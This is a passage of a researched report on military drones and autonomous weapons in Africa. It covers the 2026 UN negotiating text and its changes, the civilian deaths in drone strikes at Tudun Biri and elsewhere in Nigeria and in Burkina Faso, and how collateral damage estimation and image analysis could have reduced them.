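| Staff | Legal review, repeated after modifications (IV, 1 and 2) | How the weapon behaves, including after an update | Weapons lawyers and engineers, with the maker's data |
| Staff | Testing and evaluation (IV, 4A) | How the sensor performs in local terrain and weather | Test unit, or the maker |
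| Staff | Guidance and training (IV, 4B; V, 3B and 3C) | What the weapon can and cannot do | Instructors and writers of doctrine |
| Staff | Investigation of incidents (V, 5) | Who died, and what went wrong | Investigating officer with access to witnesses |
| Staff and weapon | Limits on duration, area and number of engagements (III, 7B) | How long the staff's picture of the area will stay true | Planner chooses the limits, software enforces them |
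| Staff and weapon | Deactivation in time (III, 7D) | That the scene has changed | Operator with a live picture and a working link |
| Weapon | Self-destruction or self-deactivation (III, 7D) | Nothing further once the weapon is active | Maker |
| Weapon | No significant change of mission parameters without a human (III, 7C) | Nothing further once the weapon is active | Maker's software |
| Weapon | Military objects only (III, 7E) | Little, if the target profile is sound | Target profile, usually set by the maker |
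| Weapon | Understandable interface (V, 3A) | How to read it | Maker |

The limits in the lower rows suit a force with few staff because they work even when nobody is checking. However, the buyer depends on the maker having built them properly, and only the testing and review that the clauses call for would reveal a fault. The limits also do not cover everything the law requires. A weapon that recognises only tanks will still attack a tank parked beside a school unless somebody has looked at the area first and kept the weapon out of it.

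### What changed by September 2026

UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists two further drafts of the report, dated 7 July and 3 September. The group adopted the final version by consensus on 4 September. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported the Dutch foreign minister's announcement that 128 states had agreed.

The July draft kept four of the five control measures and dropped measure 7E, which had confined autonomous weapons to military objects. The measure's December wording was looser than the ICRC's own phrase, "military objectives by nature", but the ICRC read it as meaning the same and asked for the restriction back. It also asked for a ban on weapons that people trigger by their presence or that have a target profile representing people, which the rolling text had never contained. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional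 Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026) made the same point about weapons that target people, but urged states to adopt the draft as it was and leave improvements to later negotiations. When the chair went through the revised draft on 3 September, he mentioned neither the restriction nor the ban among the changes.

For a force with few analysts, 7E was probably the most useful line in the text. Without it, the types of target are one of several things a state may restrict under 7B, and nothing rules out a target profile for pick-ups. An army using such a profile would need to know whether each pick-up that might drive through the area was a lawful target. Deleting 7E therefore moved work from the weapon to the staff, and the text still contained nothing on where the staff would come from.

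The wording on control also changed, from "context-appropriate human judgement and control" to "control and human judgement", with the context moved to its own paragraph. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), another machine-made transcript, records the argument. Israel's delegate feared that readers would take "human judgement and control", as a single concept, to mean continuous human control while the weapon operates. The British delegate wanted the phrase to cover the many ways a state controls its forces and equipment, not just direct human action. Human Rights Watch, by contrast, wanted the word "human" attached to both nouns. Greece could accept the new order because the paragraph still made clear that humans exercise the control.

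The version of that paragraph under debate allowed people to exercise control "directly or indirectly". The ICRC's delegate did not object in principle, since IHL requires people to control a weapon's effects in a specific attack but does not necessarily require them to steer the weapon. Bangladesh's delegate worried that human involvement could become "merely remote or procedural". Both views are reasonable, and which one applies depends on the military. "Indirect control" fairly describes the role of the F-16 pilot whose headquarters had studied the target. Where no headquarters has studied the target, an officer could still claim indirect control over a strike that nobody had judged.

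Singapore objected to a proposal that people should remain able to act on their judgement throughout the weapon's operation. Its delegate gave the example of air defence, where missiles arrive within seconds and a person has no time to intervene usefully. That is a good example for weapons that fire at missiles, but a munition that circles over a district for hours leaves plenty of time to intervene, if somebody is watching and has a working link to it.

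States also disagreed about whether all the control measures were obligatory or they could choose among them. The ICRC insisted that every autonomous weapon needs all of them, although the details vary. It also pointed out that the measures set no precise thresholds, for instance on how large an area the weapon may cover. Canada did not regard them as cumulative obligations. Bangladesh complained that phrases such as "can limit" made safeguards optional. If Canada is right, a government could adopt the measures that come with the weapon it buys, such as a self-destruct timer, and do little about human assessment. Judging by the table, this would be the cheapest way to comply.

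Another late change concerns whether people understand the weapon. Under the December text, states should ensure, through testing and training, that people understand its capabilities, limitations and anticipated effects. According to the United Nations transcript, the chair explained on 3 September that understanding is difficult to ensure, so the revised draft provided only that these things "can be understood". His summary of the adopted report, in the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, uses the same wording. A weapon can be understandable even if nobody in the army that bought it understands it, so the provision now seems to apply more to the weapon's design than to the user's staff.

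The chair also removed the paragraph on making, acquiring and transferring unlawful weapons. It was the only part of the rolling text that gave a state selling these weapons a duty about the sale itself. Some delegations would not accept "shall", which sounded like a treaty, and the chair thought "should" would weaken existing duties. Austria, Belgium and Brazil regretted the removal, and Armenia wanted the text to address the risks of transfer and diversion. The chair also shortened a later paragraph, apparently the one on internal investigations, so that it would not interfere in states' internal matters.

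By the evening of 4 September, states had agreed a version in which paragraph 36 contained the control measures, with mission parameters at 36(d), and paragraph 37 dealt with legal reviews. Paragraphs 41 and 42 also used "must" and, judging by their position, probably concern accountability. According to the chair's summary, the adopted report requires control and human judgement so that states comply with the international law applicable in armed conflict. It also specifies how people exercise that control, and adds measures to reduce risk over the weapon's lifetime and to secure accountability. Austria told the same meeting that a few delegations had brought changes at the last minute, some of them fundamental.

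### Turkey's reading of the text

Turkey, which has signed more drone supply agreements with African buyers than China has, stated its interpretation for the record a few hours before the text was adopted. According to the United Nations transcript, its delegate was ready to join the consensus on the understanding that the text creates no new legal obligations. Turkey reads the word "must" in the text as reflecting duties a state already has under the treaties it has joined. The delegate said that Turkey is not a party to Additional Protocol I and that accepting the wording did not mean accepting it as customary law that binds everyone.

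The delegate applied this to particular clauses. Each state would carry out the legal reviews in paragraph 37 according to its own obligations. Paragraph 36(d) would not prevent a weapon from acting autonomously within mission parameters a human had authorised beforehand. References to control and human judgement would not require "constant direct human control" at every phase of use. Nothing in the report would oblige anyone to share proprietary technology, source code or training data.

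Several of these points are close to what other delegations said, and the ICRC itself does not ask for direct control of the weapon at every moment. Turkey's reading of legal reviews has more practical effect on importing militaries. Stop Killer Robots (2026) pointed out to the group that Article 36 of Additional Protocol I already requires states to review new weapons. That article binds only parties to the protocol. Ethiopia, Mali, Burkina Faso and Nigeria are parties and Turkey is not, so when one of these four states buys a new Turkish weapon, only the buyer has a treaty duty to review it. The buyer would be reviewing software it did not write, from a supplier that accepts no duty to disclose the code. Turkey may well review its weapons anyway, and a buyer can ask for test results in the contract, but the report as Turkey reads it requires neither.

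### Help with meeting the duties

The December text provides very little help to a state that wants to comply but lacks the staff. It encourages states to exchange practices on legal reviews, voluntarily and subject to national security and commercial secrecy. It has no clause on funding, technical assistance or seconded experts, and no duty on suppliers to train a buyer's staff. The chair's account of the later changes includes none of these either. By contrast, the convention's amended protocol on mines, agreed in 1996, has an article on technical cooperation and assistance.

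Alongside the talks, some help is available from a UNIDIR field manual listed by UNODA. It presents realistic scenarios for autonomous weapons on land, at sea and in the air, with questions to guide the legal analysis. Some of the scenarios are set in civil wars, the kind of war most African drone users are fighting. UNIDIR also ran four workshops on such scenarios during the September session. A legal adviser could learn a good deal from this material, but it was aimed at the delegates in Geneva, and a manual can only list the questions about a target that an army's own staff would have to answer.

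### Two more years of drafting

The September report went to the convention's Seventh Review Conference, which ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026. Austria, Brazil, Mexico and four other states led a push there for a mandate to negotiate a binding protocol. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. But the conference decides by consensus, and Jurist reports that opposition from major military powers, including the United States and Russia, blocked the mandate. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia maintained that existing IHL covers these weapons.

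States agreed instead to have the expert group draft an international instrument over 2027 and 2028, and to decide only afterwards whether it should be binding. The Swiss presidency called this a significant step forward, while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. Governments can use the two years to restore the limit on targets or add a clause on assistance, though any single state can block either. Meanwhile, a military that imports an autonomous weapon has to follow existing IHL, but no treaty rule specifies what its staff must know before they switch the weapon on.

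## Identifying people from the air: analysts and pattern-of-life intelligence

Someone has to identify the people on the screen before anyone can judge whether an attack is lawful. In a well-staffed force, image analysts interpret what the camera shows at that moment, while intelligence staff record what normally happens at the location. On 3 December 2023 the Nigerian army killed at least 85 people at a religious celebration in Tudun Biri, a village in Kaduna State. The army said it had misread its drone footage.

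### What drone video shows

Much of an image analyst's skill lies in separating what is visible from what it might mean. An analyst may observe "eleven adults, three with long thin objects," but video alone can rarely support the conclusion that they are "eleven fighters."

If a picture 1,280 pixels wide covers 120 metres of ground, enough for a mosque and the crowd outside it, each pixel covers about nine centimetres. A man's shoulders are about five pixels across, and a rifle or a herder's staff is about ten pixels long and less than one pixel wide. The sensor operator can zoom in until the picture covers only 30 metres and the rifle looks four times as long, but most of the crowd is then out of view.

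Analysts rely heavily on movement, such as how someone holds an object or whether people spread out when they walk. They judge age mainly by comparing heights, which is harder when the camera looks steeply down and harder still at night, when thermal images have no shadows to measure. Small children running about are fairly easy to recognise, but a boy of fifteen usually looks like a man. Clothing is the main clue to a person's sex, but thermal images lose its colour and most of its detail. The purpose of a gathering is not visible. A funeral, a village guard drawing up its rota and a gang preparing a raid can all look like people standing in a group.

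In February 2010 a US drone crew in Nevada followed three vehicles through Uruzgan province in Afghanistan for several hours. Analysts in Florida watching the same video reported seeing children. The crew doubted this, and by the time US helicopters attacked, the word in use was "adolescents". The analysts' observation was important, but it did not prevent the attack, which killed between 15 and 23 civilians, depending on the count.

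### Building a pattern of life

Because a single view reveals so little, analysts compare it with earlier ones. Pattern-of-life intelligence is the observation of a place or person over time to tell ordinary activity from military activity. Analysts first build a baseline by logging when women fetch water, where children go in the morning, which men walk to the mosque and when the market fills. This takes about a week at minimum, since markets and Friday prayers follow a weekly rhythm, and even a month could miss a festival. A week of continuous video of one village comes to 168 hours.

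The staff then look into whatever does not fit the usual pattern. If a truck arrives at two in the morning, the crew follows it when it leaves and the analysts note where it stops. An intercepted phone call may show who was driving. Patrols and informants supply details a camera cannot, such as names, family ties and the reason for a meeting. Ideally, somebody also argues for the innocent explanation and works out what the next few hours of video should show if it is right.

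A village head can sometimes resolve in one phone call a question that a week of video would leave open, but the unit has to know that person beforehand, and the person needs a reason to answer. Kabir Adamu, a Nigerian security consultant quoted in AFP's *Nigeria air strike kills dozens of civilians* (2026), recommends that the army build trust through dialogue so that people share intelligence. AFP adds that civilians in areas that jihadists control are often assets to the military.

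The same kind of record can also put people in danger. Elke Schwarz, who studies the ethics of military technology at Queen Mary University of London, warns of "signature strikes", in which a force selects people by their behaviour without knowing who they are. A baseline helps an analyst rule people out, for example by showing that the same men meet in the same place every Friday, whereas a signature marks people as suspects. If the list of suspicious behaviour includes "men gathering at night", men at a village celebration after dark will match it.

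### How many people one patrol takes

Most published staffing figures are American and about a decade old or older. The Guardian's graphic *Staffing to operate a drone patrol of a single area* (2015) lists four aircraft and roles totalling 212 people to watch one area for 24 hours. Only 28 are pilots or sensor operators. Another 95 work in the unit that turns the drone's data into intelligence, including 30 who handle video and 12 who handle intercepted signals. An older count in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Apples and Oranges* put one Predator or Reaper patrol at about 170 people. The larger Global Hawk, an unarmed surveillance drone, needed about 260, including about 160 imagery analysts.

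Even the US Air Force could not always find enough analysts and drone pilots. Michael Donley, then its secretary, said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Balancing Act* that drones were collecting data at rates that "vastly exceed what our analysts can fully exploit". This was part of the reason for capping the fleet at 65 patrols. In 2012 the research organisation RAND warned that the service needed more staff to process video, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Will the Air Force Drown in Data?*. Government auditors found that only about a third of drone pilots had finished their training before they began flying missions, according to CorpWatch's *Drone, Inc*.

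An army that flies an occasional sortie does not need 212 people, and many of those in the graphic are mechanics and managers. The number who interpret the video is more relevant, but no such figure seems to be public for Nigeria or the other African importers. A little more is known about training. The Nigerian army reportedly bought six TB2s, and by late 2022 its officers were learning to fly combat missions with them. HumAngle's *The Long Road to Justice for Survivors of AI-Enabled Drone Wars* (2026), a yearlong investigation by a Nigerian news outlet, quotes specialists who thought the military was operating its drones within a framework designed for crewed aircraft. A jet pilot may have a target in sight for only a minute or two, so there is little reason for such a framework to require hours of watching. By April 2026 the United States was sending 200 troops to support and train Nigerian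 forces, but it is unclear whether anyone is training image analysts.

### Tudun Biri, 3 December 2023

Tudun Biri is in Igabi, a district where armed gangs, which Nigerians call bandits, come out of the forests to kidnap people for ransom. The gangs had attacked the village six or seven times. There was no security post nearby, so the villagers, Muslims and Christians together, had formed their own volunteer guard.

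That Sunday evening people came in from the surrounding hamlets for Maulud, the celebration of the Prophet Muhammad's birth. A petrol generator powered a floodlight and a DJ's sound system outside the mosque. The village had no electricity, and the children gathered around the light. Some of the volunteers were meeting to draw up the night-watch rota, and others were watching the perimeter.

At about ten o'clock an army drone, almost certainly a TB2, hit the middle of the crowd. Witnesses interviewed for Human Rights Watch's *Nigeria* said the first bomb killed about 56 people, most of them women and children. A second bomb hit people who had come to help, many of them from nearby villages. Amnesty International's *Nigeria* (2023) puts the second bomb about 30 minutes after the first, while the Human Rights Watch witnesses remembered a gap of more than an hour.

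The army does not appear to have released the video, so what the crew saw must be inferred from statements. Two days later the army blamed its own analysis, saying that personnel on a patrol flight had noticed a gathering and "misinterpreted their pattern of activities" as the behaviour of bandits. It did not say which activities. Defence Headquarters, however, claimed that suspected bandits had embedded themselves among the civilians. Amnesty International pointed out that this contradicts the army's account. If the crew had seen bandits among the worshippers, they would have had to judge whether an attack was proportionate, but the army admitted that it had mistaken the worshippers themselves for bandits.

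Soldiers gave a third version in HumAngle's *‘They Followed Wrong Intel’* (2023). They said troops had fought a gang in the forest near the village that afternoon and then lost track of it. After a tip that the gang planned to abduct people from the celebration, the troops surrounded the area to ambush the gang. When they still could not find it, they called for air support. The soldiers said the ground troops passed on the wrong grid reference, which the drone then used to fire. By 2026, at least five army officers had anonymously told HumAngle much the same.

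The army's version and the soldiers' version could both be true. A wrong grid reference could have brought the drone over the village, and the crew, expecting bandits, could have mistaken the people it saw for them. But if the soldiers' version is right, part of the army knew that civilians would be gathering for Maulud that night, because it had gone there to stop an attack on them.

In a later investigation, HumAngle also blames the drone's software. Unnamed army sources told its reporters that an automated system could not interpret the human details of the gathering, which led the operators to treat it as probably hostile. No published document confirms this, and the army's statement does not mention software. The TB2 can track objects automatically, but tracking an object is a different task from judging that the people there are hostile. HumAngle also reports that an operator pressed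 the button. On present evidence, the misidentification at Tudun Biri was a human error.

### The dead, the inquiry and the missing verdict

The day after the strike, Nigeria's emergency agency said that local authorities had buried 85 people and that the search for bodies continued. Officials and news agencies have mostly used that number since. Amnesty International counted more than 120 dead. It found that one of two mass graves held 77 people and that villagers had also buried more than 17 visitors from a nearby village, for a total of more than 94. Drone Wars UK gives a range of 85 to 120 in its incident table but mentions up to 150 in the description. The true figure is probably above 85, but nobody has published a list of names that would settle it.

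President Bola Tinubu ordered an investigation, which the military said in May 2024 was complete. Its spokesman, Major General Edward Buba, said the findings showed that the strike should never have happened, as SABC News reported, and that two officers would face a court-martial. A report of the same briefing carried by allAfrica gave the number as twelve personnel, but most other accounts give it as two. Buba described the conduct at issue as "acts of omission or commission", which could cover almost anything from a mistyped coordinate to a commander's failure to ask for a second look.

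Human Rights Watch's *Nigerian Military Should Provide Details of Investigation into Deadly Airstrike* (2024) listed what the public still did not know about the inquiry: who had conducted it, its terms of reference, methods and findings, and what the army would change as a result. In December 2024, a year after the strike, Human Rights Watch's *Nigeria Airstrike Victims Need Justice* (2024) noted that the military had still said little about the case. When HumAngle visited in April 2026, villagers had heard nothing about a trial or a verdict, and the army did not answer the outlet's questions. No outcome of the court-martial had become public when HumAngle published its investigation that August.

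The record on civil compensation is almost as unclear. Soon after the strike, a suit in the Federal High Court in Kaduna sought 33 billion naira for the families of 53 of the dead, according to allAfrica. Community leaders then disowned the suit, the newspaper *Leadership* reported. By December 2024 the state government had begun paying victims some money, but in 2026 villagers were still waiting for the *diyya*, the Islamic compensation for a wrongful death, which they say the vice-president and the governor had promised each family. The government built a road, a clinic and a school, but the school had closed because nobody paid its teachers.

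### Where better analysis could have changed the decision

The easiest time to find out why people were gathering was before the drone arrived. A phone call to the village head, or to the commander of the volunteer guard, who belonged to a state-recognised force, would have been enough. Asking the troops on the ground would also have worked, if the soldiers are right. A calendar would not have been enough, because the Prophet's birthday had fallen in late September that year and villages celebrate it on different dates afterwards.

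Once the drone was overhead, an analyst could have compared the scene with the report. The troops were looking for a gang that had escaped through the forest, but the camera showed a floodlit crowd beside a mosque. The local guard commander, Abubakar Musa, told HumAngle that "terrorists never stay in a place where there is light like that". The children in the crowd should also have been noticeable. An analyst who could not explain the mismatch had reason to ask for the coordinates again.

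The case for better analysis is strongest in the period between the first and second strikes, which lasted at least half an hour. People were carrying bodies, and relatives were arriving from other villages. An air strike on a bandit camp should have sent men scattering into the forest. Anyone watching closely should have had serious doubts, and holding fire would have saved many lives. It is not known whether anyone was watching.

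The public also does not know how long the crew observed the village before the first strike, whether any image analyst was on duty, who gave approval, or whether the second bomb followed a fresh decision. The inquiry presumably established much of this, but without its findings nobody outside the military can tell whether the army had no analysts, had analysts but did not ask them, or asked them and ignored the answer. Tudun Biri shows that people can choose a target and release a weapon without knowing whom they are attacking, but it does not prove that a shortage of staff was the cause.

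### Does the same error recur?

The best comparison is an air force drone strike earlier the same year, which killed cattle herders at Rukubi, in Nasarawa State, on 24 January 2023. Authorities in neighbouring Benue had impounded the herd for five days and would release it only if the owners moved it by truck. Starving cattle bolt when they are let out, so many young men came to help unload three trailers. The air force said its footage showed "suspected terrorists" converging around a vehicle. A call to the officials who had released the cattle would have explained the scene. Human Rights Watch asked the air force how it had verified its information and whether it had assessed the likely civilian harm, but received no answer to either question.

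| Date and place | Aircraft | Reported deaths | Apparent error |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2017, Rann | Jet | More than 50 (HumAngle) or 115 (Amnesty International) | Took a camp for displaced people for a Boko Haram camp |
| April 2021, Genu | Unclear | Unclear | A bomb missed its target and hit a wedding, according to the army |
| January 2023, Rukubi | Drone | 39 (Human Rights Watch) to 47 (HumAngle) | Took herders unloading cattle for fighters |
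| December 2023, Tudun Biri | Drone | 85 to more than 120 | Took worshippers for bandits |
| January 2025, Zamfara State | Jet | At least 16 (AFP) | Took village guards for a criminal gang |
| April 2026, Jilli | Jet | 56 (a UN report) to more than 100 (Amnesty International) | Disputed; the government says it hit the intended target |

In four of the six cases the military apparently mistook one kind of group for another, and in three of those four it attacked a gathering or a settlement. Jets flew at least two of the four, so the problem is older than the army's TB2s and does not depend on them. The table cannot show how often such errors happen, because it is a selection and the military rarely publishes its findings. Human Rights Watch adds two mistaken strikes in 2024, which killed 33 people in Zamfara and 24 in Kaduna. The air force also ordered an inquiry into reports of civilian casualties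 from a strike on 25 January 2026, according to News Agency of Nigeria's *NAF orders investigation over alleged civilian casualties in Niger* (2026). Morning Star (2026) reported that the total since 2017 had reached at least 500 civilian deaths by April 2026, and that security analysts blamed gaps in intelligence gathering and poor coordination.

The strike on Jilli, a weekly market on the border of Yobe and Borno states, fits the pattern less neatly. Officials at first confirmed a misfire, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Eboh reported for Reuters that the information minister soon said the air force had hit "confirmed terrorist targets", while the government ordered an independent investigation. By June the defence minister, Christopher Musa, was arguing that everyone at the market had been either a terrorist or a collaborator. Agbo (2026) quotes him as counting people who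 support fighters "directly or indirectly" as terrorists themselves. Selling food to fighters does not make a trader a lawful target. If the planners used Musa's standard, an analyst could have identified every trader correctly and the strike would still have gone ahead.

### When villagers and fighters look alike

Some would reply that no amount of expertise can distinguish between fighters and civilians from the air. In the north-east, fighters camp close to civilians and buy supplies in the same markets, and AFP quotes the researcher Malik Samuel on how entangled the two have become. The Islamic State's local branch pays well above market rates, so traders sell to it, some of them unknowingly because it buys through intermediaries. Armed villagers patrolling at night, like the guards at Tudun Biri, may also look just like the gang they are guarding against.

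Large intelligence staffs make the same mistakes. In August 2021 US forces in Kabul followed a white Toyota for about eight hours, decided that its driver, an aid worker, was preparing a bombing, and killed him and nine members of his family, seven of them children. The long surveillance had given the staff more observations to fit to a conclusion they had already reached.

The objection is largely right about video. It is weaker against the rest of an analyst's work, because a phone call would have explained the crowds at Rukubi and Tudun Biri. If doubt remains about whether someone is a civilian, the law requires the attacker to treat that person as one, so an analyst who says "I can't tell" has given the commander a useful answer.

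On 1 December 2026 Nigerian forces struck a wedding at Sakkiya, in Zamfara State. A commander under the bandit leader Ado Aleru was hosting it, according to security sources whose account is repeated in NigerianEye's *Military air strike kills ’15 terrorists’ at wedding hosted by bandit kingpin* (2026). A surveillance aircraft spotted suspected terrorists under some trees, "some of whom were reportedly armed", and attacked. The sources put the dead at about 15. The military said scores died, and nobody has independently confirmed either figure, according to The Rio Times' *Military Says Zamfara Strike Killed Scores* (2026).

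The guests may all have been fighters, and no evidence has emerged that any were not. But in Zamfara and Katsina, the company people keep is a poor guide to whether they belong to a gang. In June 2025 Aleru attended a peace meeting with government officials, security personnel and traditional leaders. Drone footage of that meeting would have shown a wanted man in a crowd where some people carried guns.

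## Estimating harm to bystanders before a strike

A crew that has identified its target correctly still has to consider who else the explosion would hurt. Collateral damage estimation is a set procedure for predicting how many civilians a strike may kill or injure. The fullest public account is the US Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), which a classified edition has since replaced. NATO has no method of its own and normally uses the American one, according to its *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting*. French officers who skip the estimate risk severe military or criminal penalties, according to *Collateral Damage Estimation* (2014) by CICDE, the French forces' doctrine centre.

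### Five levels of analysis

In the US method, specialists work out the distance from each weapon's impact at which the risk to civilians falls to an accepted level, and an analyst draws a line around the target at that distance. At the first three levels of analysis, the accepted risk is less than a 10 per cent chance of a serious wound for someone standing unprotected in the open. If nothing civilian lies inside the line, the estimate is "low" and the analysis stops. Otherwise the analyst moves up a level, which generally shortens the distance but restricts how the crew may attack.

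| Level | What the analyst works out | Restriction on the attack if the estimate is low |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Whether anything civilian is within reach of any conventional US weapon | None |
| 2 | The same for guided weapons only | A guided weapon |
| 3 | The same for one particular warhead and fuse | That warhead and fuse |
| 4 | Whether the blast would damage nearby buildings, given how people built them | For bombs, a delayed fuse, so that they explode underground or inside the target |
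| 5 | How many civilians the strike would probably kill or injure | Often a time of day |

The fuse matters because a bomb that explodes on the surface or in the air throws fragments across open ground. A bomb with a delayed fuse buries itself first, so the soil absorbs the fragments, although the explosion still throws out stones and earth. The building type matters because people indoors are mostly killed by the building collapsing on them, and a weak wall gives way farther from the blast than a strong one. Analysts can also move the aim point, recommend a direction of attack (most fragments fly forward), or allow for a wall between the bomb and a house.

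At the fifth level the analyst does a multiplication:

expected casualties = (affected area in square feet ÷ 1,000) × people per 1,000 square feet × casualty factor

The casualty factor is 1 for people outdoors within the radius and for people in buildings close to the explosion. It is 0.25 for buildings that only the outer half of the radius touches. US commands keep tables of how many people to expect in homes, schools, places of worship and other places by day, by night and during "episodic events" such as religious holidays. If the staff has a better count from watching the site, the analyst uses that instead.

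The analyst then compares the estimate with a cutoff value, the number of civilian casualties that higher authorities have set for the operation. If the estimate stays within the cutoff only in daytime, the analyst writes "day attack only". If a festival would raise the estimate above the cutoff, the crew has to wait until the festival ends. An estimate that exceeds the cutoff at all times is "high", and the decision goes to the defence secretary or the president unless they have delegated it. NATO's governing council similarly authorises a level of collateral damage for each operation.

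When time is short, the aircrew or a soldier directing the strike can make a "field" estimate, usually by voice. The Joint Chiefs of Staff consider this a degraded and riskier form of the method and want a certified analyst somewhere in the approval chain. Analysts must pass two exams to qualify and must make accurate estimates under supervision before working alone.

### A market with 200 people, or with 10

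This hypothetical example is simpler than the US method. A market fills a square 40 metres on each side, with 200 people spread evenly across it. A weapon kills everyone within 10 metres and nobody beyond, and the crew aims it at the middle.

- The market covers 40 × 40 = 1,600 square metres.
- The lethal circle covers π × 10² ≈ 314 square metres, or 19.6 per cent of the market.
- The expected number of deaths is 0.196 × 200 ≈ 39.

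If the crew strikes the same market at dawn, when only 10 people are setting up their stalls, the expected number of deaths is about 2. The table gives this number for other crowds and weapons.

| Lethal radius | 10 people | 50 people | 200 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 metres | 0.5 | 2 | 10 |
| 10 metres | 2 | 10 | 39 |
| 15 metres | 4 | 22 | 88 |

Doubling the number of people doubles the deaths, while doubling the radius quadruples them, as long as the circle still fits inside the market. An error in the radius is therefore worse than an error of the same proportion in the head count. But a force has to learn the radius only once for each warhead and fuse, from the manufacturer or its own tests. The head count changes by the hour, so somebody has to observe the market or ask a person who knows it.

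The estimate also depends on the aim point. If the target is at a corner of the market, only a quarter of the circle falls inside and the expected deaths drop from 39 to 10. If the target is more than 10 metres outside the market's edge, they drop to zero. Real crowds bunch around stalls and animals, so the true number could be well above or below the estimate. A US analyst would probably get a higher figure for the same bomb, because the American radius covers serious wounds as well as deaths.

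### What the method leaves out

The Joint Chiefs of Staff are fairly open about the weaknesses of their method. It does not count people whose presence nobody could predict, such as someone walking or driving past, but it does require analysts to count predictable crowds in the open, such as those in rush-hour traffic or at a football match or parade. It assumes that the weapon works as designed and ignores secondary explosions, such as when a bomb sets off stored ammunition or fuel. An estimate also goes out of date as people move.

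The American radii are based on rolling ground and soft soil. The true radius can be significantly larger on flat, open terrain, so an army that used these figures in much of the Sahel might underestimate the danger.

The most serious gap in the estimate is that it doesn't account for mistaken identification. According to a footnote in the manual, most collateral damage incidents result from "target misidentification". The estimate counts only people the staff does not already consider the target, so if analysts mistake a whole crowd for fighters, the expected civilian harm is zero, however large the crowd. At Tudun Biri, where the Nigerian army mistook worshippers for bandits, even an estimate done correctly could have been zero.

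### Burkina Faso, August to November 2023

Burkina Faso's army is fighting Islamist insurgents, including JNIM, a group linked to al-Qaeda. In late 2023 its drones struck two markets and a funeral, killing at least 60 civilians, according to Human Rights Watch's *Burkina Faso* (2024). The researchers interviewed 23 witnesses and seven people from non-governmental organisations, and obtained survivors' lists of the dead. They also studied witnesses' photographs, satellite images and drone footage broadcast on state television. They concluded that the army had used TB2 drones armed with MAM-L laser-guided bombs, because the wounds and damage were consistent with that weapon. State media reported all three strikes as successful attacks on fighters and did not mention civilian casualties. The justice minister did not answer the researchers' questions.

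The state's own footage is the best support for these findings, because it shows the attacks and the people they hit. It does not establish who those people were, so for that Human Rights Watch relied mainly on witnesses from places that JNIM controlled or besieged. Some of these witnesses may have had reason to play down the number of fighters, but witnesses to both market strikes said that armed fighters were there, which makes their accounts more credible.

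The first strike hit the Thursday livestock market outside the village of Bouro at about 9 a.m. on 3 August. Witnesses saw a white drone pass over twice before it attacked. State television said the target was a group of fighters preparing large-scale attacks. Three survivors said four motorbikes carrying fighters entered the market just as the bomb fell, and the video shows three motorbikes about 30 metres away seconds before the explosion. Hundreds of people were at the market. Survivors named 28 dead men and said they had counted 70 bodies, most of which nobody could identify.

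On 21 September a bomb hit a funeral in the village of Bidi, again at about nine in the morning. (Drone Wars UK dates this strike to 24 September, the day state television showed the video.) About 100 people had gathered in a private compound. The bomb struck a tent where older men were praying and killed 24 men and a boy. A television journalist said the drone had detected 18 motorbikes coming from the Malian border and hit them when they "stopped in a village". The video shows at least six motorbikes on a road, then cuts to the compound, about 45 metres away. The time between the two scenes is unclear. Witnesses said there were no fighters at the funeral. Some hours after the strike, soldiers came with a helicopter to evacuate some of the wounded, so part of the army probably knew that villagers were among the casualties before state television announced a success on 24 September.

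The third strike, on 18 November, hit a market near Boulkessi, just across the border in Mali. Three bombs killed at least seven men. State television called the market a logistics base and showed hundreds of people there. Witnesses described several JNIM fighters, including three in a pick-up, but said almost everyone else was a civilian. A satellite image taken at 9:49 that morning shows a large plume of smoke rising from the market.

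### What a rough estimate would have shown

At Bouro the camera showed dozens of people and animals. In a market the size of the illustrative one, a bomb with a 10-metre lethal radius would kill about 12 people if 60 were present and about 39 if 200 were. Human Rights Watch did not give the size of the market or the lethal radius of a MAM-L, so these numbers indicate only the scale of the danger. Both estimates exceed the number of fighters that three or four motorbikes normally carry. A staff officer could have done this calculation on paper while the drone made its first two passes.

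The army could have expected a crowd without a live count. A satellite image from a Thursday five months earlier shows people and animals gathered at the same spot in Bouro, and an image from February 2023 shows the market near Boulkessi. Under the US method, a market day would be an episodic event, and the analyst would have to ask whether the attack could wait until it ended. American commanders must also refer a strike to a higher authority if they cannot keep its effects from crossing a border, and the whole market near Boulkessi was across the border.

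Bidi is a harder case. Several dozen people were under the tent, out of the camera's view, and the video shows at least two men at the entrance to the compound. Counting only visible people would have given an estimate close to zero. The Joint Chiefs of Staff instruct analysts to treat a canvas tent as an outdoor space and, where nobody has observed the pattern of life, to assume as many people as in a poor rural household of the same floor area. That would probably have been far too low for a funeral. A realistic estimate required someone to watch the mourners arrive or know that a woman in the village had died. A crude estimate should therefore have stopped, or at least delayed, the two market strikes, but it might well have let the attack on the funeral go ahead.

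A smaller bomb would have reduced the harm at the markets. The TB2 can also carry the MAM-C, which weighs about a third as much as the MAM-L. In the illustrative market, halving the lethal radius cuts the expected deaths from 39 to 10.

Choosing another moment could have done more to protect bystanders. For moving targets, US analysts can draw the danger radius around each house along the likely route, and the risk is low if the target is outside all of these circles when the weapon explodes. If the television account of Bidi is right, the drone's crew saw the motorbikes on their way from the border and could have looked for a stretch of empty road. At Bouro, the crew could have let the riders leave the market and followed them. Waiting has a military disadvantage, because fighters who move in and out of crowds may get away. This disadvantage is smaller for a TB2 than for a jet that is running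 out of fuel.

None of this would have helped if the staff regarded everyone at the markets as an enemy. JNIM bars women from the Boulkessi market, and men and women sat apart at the Bidi funeral, so an officer who mistook a crowd of men for an armed group would have estimated no civilian deaths. It also would not have helped if commanders did not want to spare the civilians. That is a real possibility, because according to Human Rights Watch the army executed 223 civilians in two villages in February 2024.

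### Whether a number makes deaths acceptable

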